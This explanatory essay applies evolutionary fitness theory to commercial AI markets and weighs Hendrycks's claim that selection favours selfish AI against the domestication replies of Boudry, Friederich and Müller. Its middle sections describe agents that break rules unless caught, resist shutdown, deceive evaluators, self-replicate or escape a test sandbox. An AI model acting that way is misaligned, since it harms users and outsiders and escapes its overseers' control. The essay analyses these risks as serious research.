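# What Counts as Fitness for AI Models in Commercial Markets

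## What does it mean for an AI model to be fit in a market?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the program on data. The companies that train models, called labs, sell access to them or give the weights away, and other people choose which ones to use. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, released on a date under a name, and it may run inside a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer-service line at once. Some versions spread through thousands of products, while others attract few users and their labs withdraw them. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have noticed that this looks much like evolution by selection, but they disagree about which traits it will make common. Their disagreement is hard to follow or settle without a clear idea of what fitness would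 be for something people buy.

### Fitness and the charge of circularity

In biology, fitness is an organism's expected success at leaving offspring in a given environment. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes an experiment in which strands of RNA multiplied in a test tube using a copying enzyme. In a plain mixture, the original strand and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. The strands' relative fitness therefore depended on the mixture they were in. Likewise, a model that does well among programmers who pay by the request might do badly among teenagers who want company.

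The word "expected" allows for luck. Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. Lightning may kill a fit animal before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. On one version of this view, *x* is fitter than *y* in an environment if *x* is more likely than not to leave more offspring there than *y*.

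Treating fitness as a disposition answers an old complaint. Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory as the survival of the fittest, and if "the fittest" just means "those that survive", the slogan means only that survivors survive. A disposition differs from its outcome, so the claim that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring has some content. The reply is incomplete, though, because nobody has found one formula for the disposition that works in every case. The average number of offspring isn't enough. A lineage that leaves two offspring every year outgrows one that alternates between one and three, although both average two. After two years the first has four descendants and the second has three.

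In markets, a more practical way to make claims about fitness testable is to name the trait and the environment before looking at which models won. For example, the claim that "among consumer chatbots of similar price and ability, those that flatter more will gain users over the next year" could turn out false, while "the most popular models are the fittest" could not. In this sense, an AI model's fitness is its expected success, relative to its rivals, at being used, copied or built on in a given market, and does not measure its quality or goodness.

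The question about AI concerns traits more than individual models. A trait's fitness can be defined as the average fitness of the models that have it, but the trait may have no effect on that average. If the friendliest models also happen to be the cheapest, friendliness will look fit even if buyers care only about price. Sales figures alone won't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of price.

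### What varies and what passes on

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve. The conditions don't specify genes or any other mechanism of inheritance, and they don't require competition for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can therefore occur in a market where every model is gaining customers, just as it can in a saturated one.

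AI models plainly meet the first two conditions. They differ in price, speed, skill, tone and readiness to refuse a request, and some gain ground while others lose it. Inheritance takes more care, because several different things pass from one generation of AI to the next:

- Weights pass on exactly when someone copies the file, and largely intact when someone adjusts them to make a new model.
- Training recipes (the choice of data, the order of training, the behaviour that earns reward) pass from one version to its successor inside a lab, even when the lab trains the successor's weights from scratch.
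- System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, pass from product to product by copy and paste.
- Design habits, such as closing each answer with an offer of further help, pass between rival companies by imitation.

A population of AI agents can evolve in a market even if only their system prompts change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of twenty agents that earned money by doing arithmetic. All twenty used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its weights never changed. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

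Market selection among AI models can be more or less Darwinian. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich point out that changes in textbook natural selection are mostly small, and features descend from a few parents along separate branches. AI developers borrow good ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign whole systems. This mixes the lineages, and they argue that natural selection then "loses traction". They also ask where the variation comes from. Much of it comes from copying errors in living things, but in AI much of it is deliberate, so people's expectations about what will succeed have already shaped the range of models on offer.

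Whether a model is fit also depends on what we count. Philosophers distinguish replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, from interactors, which meet the environment as a whole and do well or badly in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces the distinction to David Hull, and later writers found that it divides what had looked like a single controversy into two. In AI, the weights, recipe or prompt would be the replicator and the working product the interactor. Suppose a lab retires version 3 of its model and puts version 4, made with the same recipe, behind the same chatbot. If we count versions, one has died out; if we count recipes, this one has reproduced; and if we count products, little has changed.

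Selection can also favour a trait at one level and act against it at another. Lewontin notes that in one strain of the mould *Aspergillus*, defective particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, but a mould left with only defective particles dies. Similarly, a chatbot setting could lead to the most return visits in every internal comparison but ruin the company's reputation over a few years.

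### Use, copying and building upon

A model can succeed commercially in three ways, and different people decide each. The term "selector" covers anyone whose choices determine which models spread.

| Kind of success | What happens | Main selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People, or software acting for them, send the model requests | Consumers; companies buying for their staff; app developers choosing which model sits behind a product |
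| Copying | Someone installs the weights on more machines, or a rival reproduces the design | People who download free weights; cloud providers; the lab itself; competing labs |
| Building upon | Someone makes a derivative model, or a lab starts its next version from this one | Developers who adapt models; researchers inside the lab |

A derivative model is made from another model by fine-tuning it (further training, usually on narrower material), compressing it, adding a small set of extra weights called an adapter, or merging it with a second model. Regulators can intervene in all three rows, for example by forbidding a sale, and so can the lab that owns the model. HumanProgress counts regulators among the sources of selection pressure on AI, along with designers, programmers and consumers.

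When a lab keeps a model on its own servers, the number of copies mostly follows use, because serving more customers takes more machines. If the lab publishes the weights, copies, use and derivatives can grow independently. Hobbyists may download a model in great numbers but seldom run it. Another model may have few direct users but many derivatives, which carry its traits into products with other names.

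Success today and success through descendants can differ even more. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each line of successors receives. Harris defines fitness as that allocation. In the long run, the programs that win are those whose whole line of descendants does well, which their own immediate fitness may predict poorly. Mean fitness is not guaranteed to rise, because a program may design a successor worse than itself, and that successor may do the same. This setting is more extreme than any present market, but a heavily used model that nobody builds on is in a comparable position, because its traits disappear when its lab switches it off.

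### From an advantage to a market share

The standard tool for tracking how types spread is the replicator equation:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here sᵢ is model *i*'s share of the market, fᵢ is its fitness, measured as a growth rate, and f̄ is the share-weighted average fitness of all the models. A model's share grows at a rate equal to its current share times the gap between its fitness and the average. A model can gain customers every week and still lose share if its growth rate is below the average.

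Suppose a market has two models. The challenger has a 10% share, and its fitness exceeds the incumbent's by 0.05 a week, so if the incumbent's use stayed flat, the challenger's would grow by about 5% a week. With only two models, the equation for the challenger's share s reduces to ds/dt = 0.05 × s × (1 − s). The solution is simplest in terms of the challenger's odds, which start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of e^0.05 each week. Over 52 weeks they grow by a factor of e^2.6, or about 13.5, to roughly 1.5 to 1, which is a share of 60%.

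The challenger gains share slowly at first, adding less than half a percentage point in its first week. It passes the incumbent in week 44, when it is gaining 1.25 points a week. If its lab had withdrawn it after six months, it would have reached only 29%, so a modest advantage may never show in the market figures if labs replace versions quickly.

The example assumes the advantage stays constant for a year, which is generous. The general form in *Replicator Dynamics* lets each type's fitness depend on the whole mix of types present. That suits AI better, because an incumbent can copy what customers like about the challenger, and a popular model may become more attractive as more software supports it. The equation also assumes a fixed list of competitors, so it can describe how two models divide a market but not how a third enters it.

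### Selection is not training

Training produces new models by repeatedly adjusting a model's weights so that its outputs score better on some measure. Selection changes how common each finished model is without changing the models themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls selection among existing models or agents Darwinian. It calls learned improvements that later models inherit Lamarckian, after the idea that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

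In Harris's formulation, the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory, gives the change in a trait's average level as the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the trait and fitness vary together across the current population, and the second measures how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait.

Suppose the two models above are scored for flattery on a scale from 0 to 1, and the incumbent gets 0.2 and the challenger 0.6. The market average, weighted by share, starts at 0.24. One week of selection raises it by about 0.002. If both labs then ship updates that score 0.05 lower than the versions they replace, the average drops by 0.05, more than twenty-five times as much. But the effect of selection accumulates, and without any retraining, the year of growth in the example would raise the average from 0.24 to 0.44.

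If flattering models became common, it might be because customers left the blunt ones or because every lab had trained its models on ratings from people who like flattery. The change alone would not show which had happened. In the second case, flattery could spread without any model losing customers. The two causes can also reinforce each other, as when a lab sees a rival's sales rise and changes its training to match.

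### Winning without foresight

Nobody has to intend the outcome of a selection process. Alchian (1950) made this point about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the drivers don't know. If the petrol were moved to another road, the traffic pattern would change without any driver changing course. On this account, firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasoning was. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated market in the same way, so the agents never learned how they earned money and received no feedback on their answers.

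In Alchian's account, profit goes to whoever does better than their actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf", so a winning model may be mediocre. Selection is also limited to what somebody has tried. If no lab has offered a model that is both candid and pleasant to talk to, we can't tell from sales figures whether people would buy one.

Luck makes fitness even harder to judge. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had been ahead since the first toss. The AI market has only a handful of large labs, so one lucky product launch could be mistaken for evidence about a model's traits.

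Alchian thought that real firms imitate visible success and experiment rather than act blindly. He treats imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the approach into a full theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms have capabilities and decision rules and search for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. AcaWiki's summary compares the firms' routines to genes. An AI lab fits this description fairly well, because its habits of training and testing are routines, and commercial success gives it the money to repeat them at larger scale. Labs look ahead much more than Alchian's drivers do, and how much that matters is one of the main disputes about AI evolution.

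### Three candidates for the winning trait

The most obvious candidate for fitness is usefulness. Buyers want work done correctly, quickly and cheaply, and they move to whichever model does it best for the money. If this is right, market share should follow performance on real tasks relative to price, and a model that makes serious mistakes should lose customers once they notice. Flattery should bring no lasting advantage. The prediction is strongest where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs.

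People often can't check a model's answers, though. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister has only the answer and how it made them feel to go on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful evaluators will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. This suggests a rival answer, that fitness means winning users' approval and holding their attention. The traits that make a model fit would then be sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or their own interests warrant) and anything else that increases engagement (how often and how long people use a product, and whether they return). This answer predicts that the more validating of two equally capable models will get better ratings and more return visits, even when its advice is worse, and that the effect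 will be larger in companionship and personal advice than in work such as accounting.

The third candidate is autonomy combined with the gathering of resources. It comes mainly from Hendrycks (2023), who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will push companies to hand over more and more decisions and that the most successful agents will be those that seek power. These are separate claims. The first is about delegated autonomy, the freedom a user grants an agent to act on a task without step-by-step approval. If such autonomy helps agents compete, buyers should prefer agents they can leave alone for longer and should give them wider permissions over time. The second is about power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or influence beyond what the task and the user's permission call for. Supporting it would require evidence that agents that overstep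 gain market share from equally capable agents that don't. Rising sales of autonomous agents would support only the claim about delegation, and we would also expect them under the usefulness answer.

All three could hold at once in different markets. They could also be hard to distinguish within a single market, since selection for one trait can make another more common even though nobody chose it.

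Even if the market clearly favours useful models, it matters whom they are useful to. A firm that buys an AI system to talk customers out of refunds may be delighted with it, but the customers lose out on refunds and have no say in the purchase. Alignment, meaning that a model does what its users and developers legitimately want, honestly and without harming others, therefore requires more than a satisfied buyer. The buyer's satisfaction is not always a reliable guide either. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will favour both the ability and the deception. Harris suggests tying reproduction to performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement, but much of what people buy chatbots for can't be tested that way.

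## Do evolutionary arguments predict obedient or selfish AI?

The prediction that winning models will seek power comes from a general argument about selection, not from sales figures. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but those will lose to selfish ones. Most of the later dispute has been about whether selection by customers and companies produces selfishness.

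### How competition is supposed to produce selfish agents

The argument starts with companies giving AI agents small jobs and checking the output. After months without a correction, checking looks like a waste of money, so they stop. In Hendrycks's example, a firm's AI has spent a year making adverts from detailed descriptions, and the firm realises it could just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. Vaguer jobs need wider permissions, and eventually agents have access to bank accounts, direct other AIs, and hire and fire staff. Firms that refuse to delegate fall behind, so the practice spreads even if managers dislike it.

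Agents also differ in the rules that limit them. A careful firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk it only when the fines would be smaller than the profits. Hendrycks claims that the second agent will generally do better because it has more options, even if it rarely breaks the law. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, in which Hendrycks restates the case, compares such agents with businesses. Most businesses obey the law, but where deceiving a regulator is lucrative and hard to detect, a firm that does it will most likely outperform its more principled competitors.

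Resistance to being switched off could spread in a similar way. The more deeply an agent is built into a company's daily operations, the harder it is to remove and the more likely it is to stay in use. An agent that gathers resources and influence can do more for its owner, but it can also use them to avoid being removed. Hendrycks lists being useful and merely seeming useful as separate traits that help an AI spread.

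"Selfish" is a technical term here for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no intention. Hendrycks's examples include lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. The second example makes the definition very wide, since a washing machine that put laundry workers out of a job would also qualify.

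Hendrycks examines whether any of the known reasons animals sometimes help each other would protect people from AIs. Kin selection favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the helper loses. AIs are not related to us, though they may be closely related to one another. Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a group of only AIs would outcompete a mixed one if the people in it contributed nothing. Reciprocity, in which one party helps another expecting something in return, lasts only as long as people have something to offer.

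People now have a great deal to offer an AI model, because they pay for the computers it runs on and decide whether it will have a successor. In today's market, the argument about reciprocity therefore supports something close to the opposite of Hendrycks's conclusion, though it does support his conclusion for a future in which AIs no longer depend on customers.

Hendrycks's main example of software evolution also points that way. Internet Explorer was entrenched because certain websites required it and Microsoft prevented people from removing it. But it became slow, insecure and incompatible with many sites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft released the last version in 2022. Being hard to remove may have delayed its decline but didn't prevent it. TikTok, another example from the paper, is less comforting because its rivals imitated it and pushed addictive short clips onto their own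 users.

### Do weaker constraints really win?

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that such an extreme conclusion lacked a formal model, though biology and economics both offer plenty to borrow from. He wanted the model to reflect that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and that not everyone wants a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to set terms for AIs. Economists study how employers who can't watch their workers can still write contracts that give them a reason to work well, and similar contracts might work with AIs. If the AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

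A small model shows what the claim about weak constraints depends on. Suppose an agent gets a chance to profit from breaking a rule in a fraction q of its jobs. Breaking the rule brings in g, but with probability p somebody finds out and the owner loses L. An agent with a strict rule gains nothing from these chances. An agent whose only instruction is not to get caught takes the chance when g is greater than pL, so its average advantage per job is:

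q × max(0, g − pL)

An extra option can't make an agent worse off if the agent can always decline it and judges it correctly, and if nobody treats the agent differently for having it.

But an agent can misjudge the chance of discovery. Suppose g is 100, L is 10,000 and the true chance is 2%. Breaking the rule then loses 100 on average. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.5% expects to gain 50, so it breaks the rule and does worse on average than the agent with the strict rule.

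The loss may also spread beyond one owner. If a thousand companies use the same model version and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scandal this year, the chance of at least one scandal is 63%. Any single company might accept its own risk, but a bad enough scandal could drive customers away from the version everywhere. Buyers may also value the strict rule itself, since an agent that will deceive a regulator for its owner might deceive the owner too.

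Agents with weaker constraints should win where misconduct benefits the person choosing the agent, is hard to trace, and doesn't damage the model's reputation. Some markets are like this, and Hendrycks is right to worry about them, but the conclusion doesn't follow from selection in general. The careless firm's agent is also following the firm's instructions. It may seriously harm outsiders without exceeding its user's permission, so its success would be evidence of misaligned commercial incentives more than of power-seeking.

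Researchers have since done some of the modelling Cowen wanted. Harris's equations include how people allocate computing power, and Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment on competition for income. But Cowen's first assumption is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI can please people by flattering them or by deceiving them about the quality of the work.

### Selection by people who look ahead

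Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they deny that we can infer from this which traits will spread. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population's position in a "Darwinian space" depends on several properties, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they reproduce but don't mutate.

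Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Foresight can affect which variants people make and which they keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second matters more, because a breeder with a clear aim could move the population towards it even if the variants were random. Dogs are their main example. Breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression, killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

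They define domestication by who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are at best half domesticated, since the overwhelming majority choose their own mates. By this standard, AI is domesticated if it reproduces only when people choose to copy it, and feral if it copies itself without people choosing to. Today's commercial models are domesticated, because their labs decide when to build a successor and what to keep from the old version.

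Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. The first premise uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes dog breeding. The second premise is true of blind selection in the wild but not of dog breeding. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but say it greatly affects what selection produces.

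They are right about this. To reach Hendrycks's conclusion, we need a specific reason to think that customers and labs reward selfishness, and the behavior of lions doesn't give us one. But the domestication argument also assumes that the people doing the selecting can see the traits they care about and act on what they see. A breeder can tell when a dog bites, but someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

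Foresight also comes in degrees, as Godfrey-Smith's framework would suggest. Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It happens when people favour the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Much of the selection among chatbots must be like this. People who return to an assistant aren't planning the next generation, and a lab that keeps whichever setting brings them back may not know why it works.

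Other dangerous technologies that developed under competition offer a partial test of these arguments. Flying has become much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and Boudry and Friederich give some of the credit to passengers' demand for safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. In both industries, Boudry and Friederich note, consumers, regulators or liability law must reward safety. That condition may be harder to meet when an AI system makes many slightly worse decisions, because they don't make the news as a plane crash does.

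They also concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that its developers understand it less well. They compare these developers to breeders before modern genetics, who selected on what they could observe and sometimes got harmful traits they hadn't selected for. For example, some potato varieties became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on. These potatoes could make people ill even though they weren't selfish.

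### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the journal *PNAS*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Very simple ecosystems are enough to produce cheating and deception. In Tierra, a program whose digital organisms compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and so did parasites of the parasites.

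They think breeders could lose control of AI as well. Farmers selected animals for fur colour or the taste of their milk, which did not make the animals harder to manage. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, predicts that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

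In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for stronger play for decades, and they now far outclass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. The example is weak because the dispute is about systems that understand what they are and how people trained them. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of either, and they report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand both.

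The livestock comparison has a gap too. Breeders selected for docility as well as for milk, and docility certainly affects control. So the outcome depends on how strongly people select for control and on how control and capability are linked. In a standard model from animal breeding, the change in controllability over one generation is:

Δ control = (covariance × selection on capability) + (variance in control × selection on control)

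The first term is a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait linked to it. Suppose the covariance between capability and control is −0.3, so that more capable systems tend to be less controllable, and selection on capability is 0.5. If nobody selects for control, it falls by 0.15 each generation. If the variance in control is 0.5, selecting for it with a strength of 0.3 would hold it steady. But if the variance in capability is 1, capability would then rise by 0.41 a generation instead of 0.5, and a lab in a hurry may not accept slower progress.

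In their published reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues assert this kind of trade-off between utility and controllability. Boudry's chess example implies that the covariance is close to zero. It could even be positive, since a model that understands instructions better may also follow them better. Neither side estimates the covariance in this exchange.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A lab may select for docility, but the platforms that adapt its model may then select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade content filters. These later choices could bring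 back traits that the lab had tried to remove.

Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people without a central programme, and many of those people weren't thinking about breeding at all. Boudry adds that having a variety of selectors makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as people have bred dogs in many directions.

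That depends on whether the selectors want different things. Shepherds and lapdog owners wanted different things from their dogs. But the owners of a thousand ad-funded apps all have much the same interest in keeping people on the screen, so their chatbots could become alike without anyone coordinating them. We therefore learn little from the number of selectors until we know how they make their money.

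### "Selfish" or "addictive by design"?

Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and they mention fighting dogs and AI weapons. In the later essay, Boudry compares chatbots bred for engagement with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Such chatbots may do real harm, but that harm comes from people pursuing profit. This matters in practice because a government can tax or sue a company into changing its product, but it can't do that to a virus.

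The cigarette comparison also shows a weakness in the dog comparison. People who breed a vicious dog have to live with it, which gives them a reason to breed gentler ones, but a tobacco company doesn't suffer the cancers its products cause. Domestication produces docile animals largely because the people who choose which animals to breed suffer from their own bad choices. When other people suffer instead, human control of reproduction guarantees very little. Chatbot users fall in between, because they choose the product and live with the results but may enjoy what harms them.

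Whether to call such a product selfish is a separate matter. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the chemical that gets users high. Boudry thinks talk of plants controlling people is redundant, like saying that poodle genes manipulate our fondness for cuteness. He says that if AI will manipulate us only in this sense, the concern extends a familiar worry about addiction.

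Boudry is mostly right about the word "selfish". If we know that a company made its chatbot hard to put down because that was profitable, calling the chatbot selfish adds nothing. But "addictive by design" implies that somebody designed it to be addictive, which may not be true. Suppose twenty companies each try small changes to their chatbot's manner, keep whatever brings users back and copy one another's successes. They could end up with an addictive product that none of them intended or could fully explain. Boudry and Friederich accept that taking the replicator's point of view helps when people copy things without much reflection, as they do with superstitions, earworms and fads. It might sometimes help with chatbot habits too.

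The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. A trait that a company designs for profit should fade when it stops being profitable, such as when the company charges a flat fee and each extra conversation costs it money. A trait that spreads because users like it and developers imitate whatever is popular could persist even then. Either way, the danger doesn't depend on the words used to describe the trait. Ramsey and Tao state that view in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous".

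### Deception and who gains from it

Deception is the hardest case for the domestication argument, because a system that deceives its developers can survive their attempts to select against it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfish aims to pass inspection must already have them, so the deception can't explain where they came from. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many versions without the developers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

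This counts against the idea that selection alone would produce a scheming AI. It counts less against simpler forms of deception, which need no hidden aim. In Harris's model, deceiving evaluators spreads whenever it increases fitness, whether or not the systems want anything.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and argues that language models don't really deceive at all. A moth with misleading markings has no intentions, but its genes have a stake in the outcome because they become more common if the markings work. According to Boudry, a deployed language model has no such stake, since its future propagation doesn't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. On this view, the model only reproduces the appearance of deception, which it learned from human writing.

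This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Boudry's earlier essay that deceptive behaviour seems to lower an AI's fitness because labs retrain the models and select against it in later releases. If that is true, propagation does depend on deception, and a model that deceives unnoticed will fare better than one that is caught. No single running copy has anything at stake, but the training recipe the lab carries forward can still become more or less common, much as the moth's genes can. Whether labs catch enough deception to make it a disadvantage has to be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

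### How close is feral AI?

The two sides agree about feral AI more than their tone suggests. Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, we should expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this a grave danger. They add that even then selection might not be blind, because very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or through malice.

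Containing selfish AI would be difficult because any imperfect control favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point from Müller and colleagues but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have developed in response to each other for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI systems need us as hosts, a condition that also limited Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity.

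Researchers disagree about how close AI is to forming an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues see some current research as moving slowly in that direction. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the system archives the results as parents for later versions. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce largely by scoring well on two sets of programming problems that people chose, which makes the system a breeding programme.

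Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary for *PNAS*, and Müller and colleagues' reply appeared in July 2026. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also cite two reports of AI systems copying themselves. In one, the systems did so without explicit prompting, and in the other they exploited weaknesses in the host computers to make unauthorised copies. They grant that evolution didn't cause this behaviour, but say the behaviour makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

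Boudry replies that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, citing resistance to nuclear power as an example, but still endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Commenters on that essay pointed to a more recent incident, in which an agent system running OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident weakens any claim that domestication is complete, though a feral population would also require copies that survive, make further copies, and differ from one another in ways they pass on.

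Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that "breeder" and "ecosystem" are hard to use in law until someone defines the boundary between them. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities. A model that can't copy itself might still be part of software that automatically tests variants and deploys the best ones.

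### Where the predictions differ

The dispute over ordinary commercial models, which people still choose and copy, depends on several claims that evidence could settle. Boudry already cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing labs towards better alignment. The table lists what each side should expect to find.

| Question | If competition favours selfish traits | If choosers get the traits they want |
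|---|---|---|
| What happens to a model that deceives or breaks rules? | It keeps its customers, because they rarely find out | It loses customers, or its lab trains the behaviour out |
| Do different selectors pull the same way? | Products converge on whatever holds attention or brings in revenue | Products diverge to suit different buyers |
| Does capability come at the expense of control? | More capable versions are harder to control unless labs give something up | There is no steady link, or labs correct for it cheaply |
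| Does it pay an agent to exceed its permissions? | It gains share from equally capable rivals that stay within theirs | It loses share to them |
| Do harmful traits outlast the profit in them? | They persist where they cost the company money | They fade once the incentive changes |

The answers could vary with the buyer. The domestication argument should be strongest where the people choosing a model can check its work and bear the consequences of its mistakes.

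## What do paying developers reward when they choose a model?

Software developers who build AI into their products are better placed than most buyers to judge a model. They pay for every request, can test whether their product works, and lose customers if it doesn't. Competition should therefore reward usefulness in this market if it does so in any.

Much of the evidence about developers' choices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major lab. Developers there pay the lab's own price plus a small fee, and they can switch models by changing one string in their code. Prices are per token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses archived copies of OpenRouter's public pages to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. Traffic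 grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens a week over that period.

The study treats each model version as a separate product, because its weights never change after release. Comparing versions released two years apart requires a common scale of ability. The benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis tests most widely available models, but it often revises its tests and rescales its overall index. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each version a single capability score, with a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. GPT-4o from May 2024 scores zero, and one point equals one standard deviation across the models on sale.

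### How capability and price affect a model's share

The study uses a logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices among competing products. Each developer picks the version that is worth most to them. Part of that worth is common to all developers, such as the model's capability and price, and part depends on the developer's own needs. With a standard assumption about how those needs vary, the model gives an equation for market shares:

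ln(sᵢ / s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other terms

Here sᵢ is version *i*'s share of all tokens, kᵢ is its capability and pᵢ is its price. The "outside option", s₀, is the share of everything the study doesn't model separately, including free models and small ones without benchmark scores. The other terms cover speed, how much text a model can take in at once, whether it reasons at length before answering and whether its weights are public. The equation also includes a constant for each lab and each week.

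The estimates are θ = 2.74 for capability and λ = 0.69 for price. Raising a version's capability by half a standard deviation would multiply its share relative to the outside option by e^(0.5 × 2.74), or about 3.9. Halving its price would multiply that relative share by 2^0.69, or about 1.6. When a model's share is small, its actual share grows by almost the same factor, so the same capability gain would take a 1% share to 3.8%. A 20% share would rise to about 50%, a smaller proportional gain, because the model would have fewer customers left to win.

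On these figures, a model half a standard deviation behind a rival would have to cost about a seventh as much to sell equally well. That is a very large premium for ability, but the estimate of price sensitivity behind it is shaky, because the study compares versions that already sell at different prices instead of varying prices in an experiment. Expensive versions may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

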